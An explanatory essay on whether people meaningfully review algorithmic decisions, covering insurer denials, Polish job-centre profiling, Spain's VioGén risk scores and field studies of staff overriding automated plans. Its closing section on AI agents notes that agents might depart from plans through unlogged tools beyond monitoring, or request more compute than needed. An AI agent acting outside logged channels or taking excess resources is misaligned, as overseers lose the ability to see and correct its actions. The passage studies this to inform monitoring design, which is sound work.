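Some states have since passed laws about who may deny care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only physicians and other qualified health professionals to decide whether care is medically necessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review denials based on medical necessity personally and to use independent judgement. These laws probably do little for Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans.

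Requiring a clinician to decide would also have little effect on the target. UnitedHealth Group already says that a physician makes every denial. A physician could assess each file individually, as the federal rule requires, and the target could still influence which files reached the physician and how strongly the care manager had argued for more time. To prevent this, a regulator would have to examine how insurers evaluate their staff. Even without a target, officials may avoid departing from a plan for fear of blame, but an employer can remove a target much more easily than that fear.

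### The Lokken lawsuit in late 2026

The lawsuit takes its name from Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing home on 20 July, after less than three weeks of physical therapy, although his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced mobility. He lost his appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that his family paid for his care for nearly a year until he died.

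His estate and another patient's estate sued in November 2023, and other patients and families have since joined the suit. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says the suit has no merit, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs proceed with their claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care, so the main question is whether the company kept that promise. A court could answer it without deciding whether any particular patient needed a longer stay.

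In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how it developed and used nH Predict. The court did not require it to disclose the tool's source code, rules or data, so the case may reveal little about how the estimates are calculated. The court also did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage.

The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) claims that members paid too much for their plans because they didn't get the human review they were promised. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar customers from challenging prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs say the request came too late.

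In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) lists representatives of the estates of two more patients who had earlier sued in their own names.

The March order also covers care managers' performance, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017. These could show whether naviHealth punished care managers solely for missing the length-of-stay target, and whether care managers supported fewer extensions after the target fell from 3% to 1%.

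## Why Polish and Spanish officials rarely changed a computed classification

naviHealth's care managers had a strong reason to follow the prediction, since they risked discipline for missing a target. Polish job-centre clerks and Spanish police officers had an explicit power to reject a computed classification, but they rarely used it. In both countries, a scoring formula put a person in a category that determined what public help they got, and an official had to confirm or change the category first. Neither formula used machine learning.

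### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

From 2014, clerks in Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people at a computer, which scored the answers together with facts such as disability and place of residence. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas describes 24 pieces of data, each worth 0 to 8 points. Clerks had to fit what people told them into preset answers, and one question had 22 of them. The total score put each person in one of three profiles.

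| Profile | Share of people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, and some other services if justified |
| II | 65% | The widest range, including training and subsidised work, with penalties for not cooperating |
| III | 33% | Very little, but no duty to look for work |

Places on employment programmes were scarce. In 2011, fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people got one. About 90% of the registered unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority, so clerks were fairly free to choose whom to help. The labour ministry introduced profiling partly to regain control over that choice, so a clerk who overrode a profile was using the discretion the ministry wanted to limit.

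The law created the profiles without saying who belonged in which. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, only the profiling tool contained the criteria, and the ministry refused several times to release them. In a 2025 comparison of the law and the algorithm, Mazur found discrepancies that reflected political decisions and went far beyond what coding a legal text requires. A clerk who suspected a mistake therefore had no official definition of a correct profile to check the result against.

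### Why clerks left the profiles alone

A clerk could replace the computed profile but reportedly had to record a reason. Niklas says the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, collected data from 100 labour offices and conducted interviews for a 2015 report, which it summarises in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016). This research is usually credited with the finding that clerks changed fewer than 1% of profiles. That figure is best treated as approximate, and a national average can hide large differences between areas. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the computer's result was final in many areas, while in others it was only one part of a broader assessment.

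The usual explanations are that clerks had too little time for each case, had too little training, and feared questions from their superiors. All three are plausible, but interviews can't show how many changes each one prevented. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how clerks oversaw the algorithm, which supports the general idea that working conditions matter. Automation bias is therefore at most part of the explanation, and warning clerks about it would not fix a lack of time or of support from managers.

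Fear of blame can discourage even a confident clerk from changing a classification. Suppose she is 70% sure that a man in profile III would benefit from a training course. If she moves him to profile II and he drops out, the record will show that she made the change. If she leaves him in profile III, nobody will learn whether he would have finished. So even without a threat of discipline, she has a reason to accept a score she thinks is probably wrong.

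The override rate also leaves out any influence clerks had on the score. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions might be adjusted to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk could do this during the interview by choosing a different preset answer. The computer would then produce the profile the clerk wanted, and there would be no override to count or explain. Human judgement may therefore have affected many more than 1% of profiles.

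### How Polish profiling ended

In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights objected that the law allowed the use of personal data without proper safeguards. On 6 June 2018, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, the Tribunal ruled against the system on procedural grounds, because a ministerial regulation had set out which data the state could use when this required an act of parliament.

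The government then decided to scrap profiling, which ended in 2019. The ruling was about data protection, so it did not settle whether the clerks' review was meaningful.

### Spanish police may only raise the score

VioGén is the Spanish system for allocating scarce police protection to women who report violence by a current or former partner. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), police had used VioGén to assist more than 831,500 women and carry out over 7.1 million risk assessments since July 2007.

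A police officer fills in a form about the violence, the aggressor and the victim. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, and each level comes with compulsory police measures. The officer makes the final decision but may not lower the level, even with convincing evidence that it is too high. The current rules allow the officer to raise it when signs of danger that the form doesn't cover make this necessary for the woman's protection.

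Spanish police officers rarely raise the risk score that VioGén computes. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites officials who say that police accept the score about 95% of the time, although they are trained to overrule it when the evidence calls for it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police staff have training in gender violence and that some of those without training follow the software blindly, but also that the tool performs reasonably well.

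### An audit without the data

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, first approached the interior ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament helped. It offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free. Officials responded well to the offer but did not act on it, and Eticas never got the data it asked for. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) therefore uses public court records and interviews.

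The court records covered 126 women who went to the police and were later killed by their partners or former partners. The records showed whether each woman had received protection, but not her VioGén score or whether an officer had changed it. Eticas could look for women the system had failed, but it couldn't tell whether the formula or the officer was responsible.

The interviews are more informative about the quality of the scores. More than 80% of the 31 women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About 35% never learned their risk level. Eticas found the women through a survivors' foundation, so their experiences may not be typical. But if an officer records a frightened woman's confused answers, both the score and the officer's judgement may be based on the same bad information.

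The ministry says that police officers, not the software, make the decisions. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that it announced an overhaul in January 2025, after officials had faced questions about the system's effectiveness. A new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished the lowest of the five risk levels, "no apreciado" (negligible), partly because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. An official quoted by the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) said that new indicators and better calibration had reduced the risk of error.

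The new protocol still lets officers change the level only upwards. Abolishing the negligible level makes future override rates hard to compare with the old 5%. Officers can no longer raise a woman's level from negligible to low, so the acceptance rate could increase even if they were just as careful as before. VioGén remains in use, and the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad del Ministerio del Interior* (2026) records a June 2026 agreement to bring units in the Balearic Islands into the system.

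### What a low override rate can mean

Like the approval rates for coding agents, an override rate of 1% or 5% doesn't show whether officials are really reviewing the scores, because most scores may be right. The share of scores that officials change is:

share changed = (share wrong × share of those corrected) + (share right × share of those changed by mistake)

Three very different offices could each change 80 of 10,000 classifications, or 0.8%:

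| Office | Wrong scores | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores changed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate score, careful officials | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Poor score, officials who rarely object | 2,000 | 80 | 0 | 1,920 |
| Poor score, officials who change scores at random | 2,000 | 16 | 64 | 2,048 |

Trust probably doesn't explain why Polish clerks accepted the profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% of job centres called profiling useless and 80% wanted it changed. These were the views of job centres, not individual clerks, and some centres may have disliked profiling because they had little help to give anyone. Still, with so many centres dissatisfied, clerks would probably have overridden more than a handful of profiles if doing so had been easy.

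It is harder to say whether the profiles were accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), point out that restricted access to algorithms makes their credibility difficult to assess. Even with full access, someone would first have to decide what a correct profile was, since the law didn't define one.

The Spanish scores contain useful information. According to interior ministry figures in The Star's 2024 article, about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm, so these two levels are at least in the right order. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women (56%) had negligible or low scores. According to Eticas, those two levels made up 87% of active cases in 2021, so women with higher scores were greatly overrepresented among those killed. The comparison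 is rough because the killings took place over many years and protection may have saved some women with high scores.

But the scores also miss a lot of violence. If the 8% and 14% rates applied to the active cases of 2021, between 9 and 10 of every 100 women would report further harm after a negligible or low score. Officers who raise at most 5 scores in 100 would miss about half of these women even if they chose perfectly. This doesn't prove that officers are careless, since nobody can foresee every attack, but it does show that a well-informed officer has plenty of room to improve on the score.

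Two other pieces of evidence suggest that habit or workload plays a part. Eticas cites 2020 research that found officers relied more on the automated result when the pandemic increased their workload, even though the extra work didn't make the scores more accurate. The 95% acceptance rate also seems to have barely changed. Eticas takes it from a 2014 source, and officials gave the same figure ten years later. In between, the ministry revised the form, and the share of active cases at the negligible level fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021. If officers were mainly correcting errors, the rate should probably have changed when the form did. However, officials may have been repeating an old number.

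### Data that would separate the explanations

A blind second assessment would be the most useful test. Experienced assessors would classify a random sample of cases from the files without seeing the score or the official's decision. If they disagreed with about 1% of the Polish profiles, the clerks' low override rate would look reasonable, but if they disagreed with 20%, the clerks probably missed most of the errors. Two assessors would have to classify each case separately so that the test could account for disagreement between experts.

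The ministry could also look at which scores Spanish officers raise. In an earlier version of the form, a total of 21.8 meant low risk and 21.9 meant medium risk. Officers who exercise judgement should raise more scores just below such a boundary, where a small piece of extra information justifies a higher level. If they raise scores equally often across the range, they may be paying little attention to individual cases.

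A third test would compare the same officers on quiet and busy days. If they raise fewer scores on busy days and the cases are otherwise similar, lack of time is a likely cause. To test whether officers can recognise a wrong score, trainers could insert some into old case files. Doing this deliberately in a live case would be indefensible, because the woman needs protection now. Staff in Allegheny County faced a similar test by accident when a technical fault displayed wrong scores.

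As in Allegheny County, outcomes alone can't settle the matter, because they depend partly on the help or protection that each person got.

### What a one-way power does

An official who can change scores in only one direction cannot correct every error. If 20 of 100 scores are wrong, half of them too high and half too low, a Polish clerk who caught every error would change 20, while an equally careful Spanish officer could change only 10. Despite this limit, Spanish officers changed a larger share of scores than Polish clerks did.

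The restriction is reasonable, like Allegheny County's one-sided approval rule, because a score that is too low can lead to a woman's death, while one that is too high wastes police time. It also protects officers from pressure by a short-staffed superior who wants a lower level. Poland's clerks had no protection from pressure in either direction.

But although the rule prevents officers from lowering a score, it doesn't give them a reason to raise one that is too low. Under the 2025 protocol, police must reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days, compared with 60 or 90 days for a low-risk one. If an officer raises a woman from low to medium, police must therefore reassess her case two or three times as often, in addition to giving her more protection. Accepting the score is easier for an overworked officer, who can also point to the computed result if something goes wrong.

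Raising scores too freely could also harm other women. Eticas reports that the designers of an earlier version set the boundaries between risk levels partly to match available police resources. In 2021 there were about 29,000 active low-risk cases and 8,350 medium-risk ones. If officers had raised a tenth of the low-risk cases to medium, the medium group would have grown by about 35%. Without more police, each woman in it would probably have received less attention.

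Officers who think a woman's risk is lower than her score have other ways to act on that belief. They fill in the form and can revise it for up to 72 hours before the final version goes to the court, so they can change a doubtful sign of danger to "no" or "don't know". There is no evidence of how often officers do this deliberately, and it would never appear in an override rate. They may also close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. Closing a case at least requires them to contact the victim, make a new assessment and record both.

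The one-way rule also means that the ministry can learn from overrides which dangers the form misses, but not which questions exaggerate the risk. To find out, it could let officers record a lower estimate that does not affect the woman's protection, then compare those estimates with later reports of violence.

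## Field studies of staff who depart from automated orders and schedules

Polish clerks and Spanish police officers rarely changed a computed classification, and it was hard to tell whether they should have changed more. Staff decisions are easier to judge in shops and warehouses, where a manager learns within days whether a product sold out or how long an order took to pack. Several companies have let researchers measure what happens when staff depart from an automated plan. A gate that blocks departures is useful if most of them are mistakes, but wastes money if most of them correct the plan.

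### Good and bad overrides in one average

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, report an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool for stocking decisions. The tool's algorithm is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a learned model, an optimiser or a simple rule. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones.

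A retailer that looked only at the average might ban overrides and lose the gains on growing products. The difference is probably because newer products have short sales histories, so the tool has little data, while a merchant may have heard about demand from customers. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at a large retailer, where managers improved on a predictive model when it had little history or conditions were uncertain. They did worse under pressure from other people. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, 37% of their overrides for independently owned stores were decisions not to stock a product, compared with 7% for company stores. The managers were following the owners' preferences, and many of the rejected products would probably have sold.

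Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, has tested the effect of blocking overrides of its pricing system. A model forecasts demand for each product at 15 discount levels, and an optimiser then chooses the discounts. Category managers can override these choices, but only to lower a price, and they always propose the same discount in every country.

Zalando already had an approval gate for price overrides, according to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Pricing managers had to approve each country's overrides in batches that could contain thousands of products. They checked only whether the overall level of discounts suited the country's business constraints, which protects a discount budget but won't catch a bad price for a single product.

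Huelden and colleagues, most of whom worked at Zalando, ran two randomised experiments in which the company blocked price overrides that its managers had proposed. For the first, they used software to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and selected the half of overrides that looked worst. Over 15 days, blocking these overrides cut sales of the affected products by 65% but raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large in percentage terms partly because profit was small with the overrides in place, as some of these products were losing money.

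The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treatment group for 13 days. Profit on the affected products did not change measurably. But when Huelden and colleagues divided the overrides by predicted quality, they found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half may have increased it, although that estimate was imprecise. Zalando would therefore probably have gained from blocking only the worse overrides.

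The results of overrides vary by person as well as by product. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of the bail judges it covers did worse than a predictive algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An employer could use such evidence to exempt staff with a good override record from needing approval, if it had enough past decisions to tell skill from luck.

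### Time lost in reordering scans

Some departures do more harm than good even though each one looks sensible. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.4 million readings of medical scans by doctors who could read scans out of their assigned order. The plan only set the order of work, so it was closer to a simple rule than to an optimiser or a learned model. Doctors tended to group similar scans and to pick scans they expected to finish quickly.

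Ibanez and colleagues used instrumental variables to separate the effect of departing from the effect of the pressure doctors were already under. Doctors may reorder their work when they are under pressure, so comparing days with many departures to days with few could be misleading. The method relied on the fact that scans reached the doctors' queues at random, so chance decided which doctor had several similar scans or a temptingly short one.

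Departing from the assigned order made the doctors less productive, especially when they took the shortest scans first. They also slowed down when they grouped similar scans themselves. Yet they worked faster when similar scans happened to arrive together, which suggests that repetition helps but that searching the queue for similar scans takes more time than it saves.

As doctors gained experience, they departed more often, but each departure reduced their productivity less. Ibanez and colleagues found the same when they measured experience by the number of scans read. More frequent departures can offset the smaller loss from each one. For example, if a new doctor reorders 20% of scans and loses 10 seconds each time, and an experienced doctor reorders 40% and loses 5 seconds each time, both lose an average of two seconds per scan. A gate would help only if it discouraged doctors from trying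 to reorder scans, since every request would add to the time they already lose deciding.

### Departures that fill a gap in the plan

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) gives a more favourable account of staff who changed automated orders. It covers 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets, where an automated system proposed orders. The system was designed to minimise costs, so it was closer to an optimiser than to a learned model. Managers regularly moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. How much they moved depended on practical matters such as shelf space and the number of items in a case relative to normal demand.

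van Donselaar and colleagues conclude that the managers added value, because they took account of two factors that the system ignored. A gate that held managers to the proposed orders would have lost this value, and a reviewer at head office might well have seen only an order placed on the wrong day.

Staff have more room to improve on a plan when it is very simple. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, worked with a chain that introduced order recommendations in some stores and left others unchanged. The recommendations came from a moving average, which estimates future sales by averaging recent ones. Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger quantities, and said in interviews that they expected a rise in demand that the system had not yet detected.

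The stores' service levels, a measure of how well they keep products available, improved by 2.9% without extra stock. Managers also spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. These gains came from the rule and the managers' changes together, so they don't show how much the changes contributed.

### Which order cuts to block

An employer that can't review every departure needs a way to pick out the bad ones. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* tests one such method on orders for packaged meat and ready-made meals at a European supermarket chain. The chain's software combines a sales forecast with an optimiser that weighs the risk of running out against the cost of unsold stock. In each store, one employee per product group reviews the proposed orders and may change any of them.

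The researchers suspected that staff misread sales figures after a product had run out. Suppose a store sells all 10 of its ready meals by noon, though customers would have bought 18. The software allows for the lost sales and proposes an order of 18. The employee sees that only 10 were sold and cuts the order. This mistake is called censorship bias, because the sales figures leave out demand that went unmet once the shelf was empty.

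Staff cut about 21% of proposed orders in the week after a product ran out, compared with 15% at other times. The gap shrank to 1.9 percentage points when the researchers controlled for other factors. Cuts after a recent shortage were also riskier, with a 37% predicted chance of the product running out again, compared with 15% after cuts to products that hadn't recently run out.

The researchers then used records from two more stores to simulate three rules for automatically blocking cuts. Staff there had cut 842 orders, and the product later ran out in 154 of those cases. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's figures.

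| Cuts the software would block | Number blocked | Product later ran out | Harmless cuts blocked per harmful one | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the average cut | 549 | 111 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Larger than the average cut | 293 | 43 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Any cut within a week of running out | 128 | 51 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Blocking cuts at random would stop about 4.5 harmless ones for each harmful one. Blocking large cuts stops even more harmless ones for each harmful one, yet it makes money, while blocking small cuts loses money, because a large cut that goes wrong loses more sales. An employer that counted only mistakes would therefore choose the wrong rule.

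The rule about recent shortages is by far the best. It blocks 15% of the cuts, including a third of the harmful ones. Three in five of the cuts it blocks would have been harmless, but the rule is still worthwhile because a lost sale costs much more than a spare meal.

A simulation on past records can't show how staff would react to the rule. They might cut orders earlier or by other means. The researchers also count a block as correct whenever the product later ran out, even though the block would sometimes only have delayed the shortage. They suggest a milder version in which the software warns the employee but doesn't block the decision.

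### When a gate pays

A gate pays when the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it blocks plus the cost of review. For each departure that reaches a reviewer:

value of the gate = (share harmful × share of those refused × average harm) − (share helpful × share of those refused × average benefit) − cost of one review

The drawbacks of review include any loss from delay, which for a donated heart can outweigh everything else. Departures that monitoring misses don't add to the benefits or the drawbacks of review.

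Suppose a department proposes 1,000 departures a year and a reviewer checks them all. A helpful departure gains $100, a harmful one loses $100, and each review costs $15. As in the earlier example, the reviewer refuses 70% of the harmful departures and 10% of the others.

If 30% of departures help, the reviewer prevents $49,000 of harm, blocks $3,000 of benefit and costs $15,000, so the gate is worth $31,000 a year. If 70% help, the reviewer prevents $21,000 of harm and blocks $7,000 of benefit at the same cost, so the gate loses $1,000 a year. The table shows what a year's departures add to the department's results under the gate and under two simpler policies.

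| Policy | 30% of departures help | 70% of departures help |
|---|---|---|
| Staff depart freely | −$40,000 | +$40,000 |
| Approval gate | −$9,000 | +$39,000 |
| No departures allowed | $0 | $0 |

A ban works better than the gate in the department where most departures do harm, because it needs no review and stops the 210 harmful departures that the reviewer would have approved. In the department where most departures help, staff do slightly better when they can depart without approval. With these figures, the gate is the best of the three policies only if between 37.5% and about 69% of departures help.

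This result can change with the size of the harm. If a harmful departure costs $300 instead of $100, the gate in the 70% department gains $41,000 a year and beats both alternatives. The same reasoning supports Allegheny County's approval rule for dismissing high-risk reports. But a gate may not be worth its cost if the reviewer is careless. With the original figures, a reviewer who refuses 5% of requests, whether harmful or not, would save at most $5 a review even if every departure were harmful, and each review costs $15.

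An employer can also review only the departures most likely to do harm. Suppose software in the 70% department flags 250 departures, of which 200 are harmful. Reviewing only those 250 gains $9,750 a year, whereas reviewing all 1,000 lost money. Blocking all 250 without review gains $15,000. Zalando's margin comparison and the supermarket's rule about recent shortages both select departures this way.

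To use the calculation, an employer has to know what share of departures help. It can't learn this from a log of departures, just as it can't be learned from Allegheny County's files which dismissals were right. Zalando found out by blocking some overrides at random and comparing the results.

### Changing the plan instead

In the 70% department, a perfect reviewer who cost nothing could add at most $30,000 a year by stopping all 300 harmful departures. Changing the plan can add more, because it also improves cases in which staff should have departed from it but didn't.

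Suppose that half of the department's 700 helpful departures correct for the same missing fact, such as which days the loading bay is busy, and that staff make this correction in only half of the cases that need it. Adding the fact to the plan would gain the department $100 in each of the 350 cases that staff miss, or $35,000 a year before the cost of the redesign. Staff would also no longer need to make the other 350 changes by hand.

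In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an optimiser tells packing workers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the departures made packing slower.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of workers' departures from an algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something that the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. For example, a worker may take a bigger box because the items fit the small one only if they are arranged like a jigsaw puzzle.

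Asking a supervisor to approve each change would be impractical. In a warehouse that packs 100,000 packages a day, a 5.8% rate of changes would mean 5,800 requests. At 30 seconds each, supervisors would spend about 48 hours a day on them.

Sun and colleagues instead used machine learning to predict when workers were likely to switch to a larger box, and the new algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, so about four-fifths of the switches remained. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. At Alibaba's scale, the potential saving was more than $2.6 million a year, according to the Olin Blog, which is published by a co-author's business school.

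The same approach could help the doctors who read scans. They work faster when similar scans arrive together, so software could group the scans before they reach the queue, and doctors wouldn't have to search for similar ones themselves.

A redesign based on what staff do can also build in their bad habits. If a stocking model were trained on the decisions of the managers who deferred to store owners, it would apply the owners' preferences to every order. Designers therefore need to know why staff depart from a plan and whether doing so helps. This is a good reason to record departures even where nobody has to approve them, and not to punish staff for making them.

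Amazon may be moving toward enforcing its staffing software's recommendations. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) relays a Business Insider report about software that rechecks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving workers between parts of a warehouse. Managers override or avoid it and complain that it overreacts to brief dips in the number of packages and doesn't account for which workers are good at which jobs. One planning document described "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026. Amazon replied that the document was an early draft and that the company is testing the tools at a few sites to inform managers, not to replace their judgement.

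According to HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, an internal Amazon report argued that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless the algorithm is in control. This is partly true because a manager who changes the plan prevents anyone from seeing how it would have worked. But Amazon could find out by enforcing the plan on randomly chosen shifts for a few weeks. If the managers' complaints are right, permanent enforcement would stop them from correcting the plan's faults.

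### What profit and speed leave out

The supermarket results depend heavily on the choice of measure. The profit estimates leave out the harm to a shop's reputation when customers find an empty shelf. The researchers cite a study of grocery retail that puts this cost at six times the lost profit. With that cost included, blocking small cuts would return more than four times what it costs instead of losing money. The estimates also leave out customers who buy a different meal instead, and counting them would reduce the benefit of every rule.

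Zalando's experiments lasted about two weeks. Blocking overrides sharply reduced sales, and Zalando may have had to discount the unsold clothes more at the end of the season. If so, the short-term profit figures make the managers' discounts look worse than they were.

Speed is a poor measure of good work when some tasks matter more than others. A doctor may be right to read an urgent scan out of turn, even if they read fewer scans that day. Reading faster also doesn't help if the doctor misses more tumours. In a warehouse, faster packing may require larger boxes, which use more cardboard and take up more space in a lorry.

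Adding up gains and losses also leaves out who receives them. This hardly matters when a shop orders too many ready meals, but it is very important in kidney allocation, where skipping patients can change who gets a transplant without changing how many people do.

### Departures by AI agents

The cost-benefit rule applies to AI agents as well as people, but an employer can't assume that the same share of departures will help. Software can sort a queue almost instantly, so an agent would lose little of the time that doctors lost searching theirs. An agent also has no reason to avoid a box that is awkward to pack unless its instructions account for the worker's difficulty.

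Agents may also lack the information that made some human departures valuable. A store manager talks to customers and can see how much work a delivery will create. An agent usually has only the records and tools that people have connected to it, and the planning software may already use many of them. The agent could still have more information about its own task than the planning software does, for instance if it has just read the error messages from a failed job.

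Mistakes by AI agents can spread further than mistakes by staff. Merchants and judges vary in skill, and an employer can learn whose overrides to trust. But a thousand copies of the same model may all misread a situation in the same way. The average harm of a single departure would then understate the risk, because many harmful departures would happen at once.

Departures were also easier to monitor in the human studies because supermarket and pricing staff entered their changes in the company's own software, where researchers could count them. An AI agent might depart from the plan through a tool that nobody logs, so the assumption in the worked example that every departure reaches the reviewer is too optimistic.

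Agents are easier to experiment on than staff, however. A company can run an agent several times on copies of the same task, allow the departure in some runs and block it in others, and compare the results before the agent does any real work. It could also look for warning signs like the empty shelf, such as agents requesting more compute than they need just after a job has failed.
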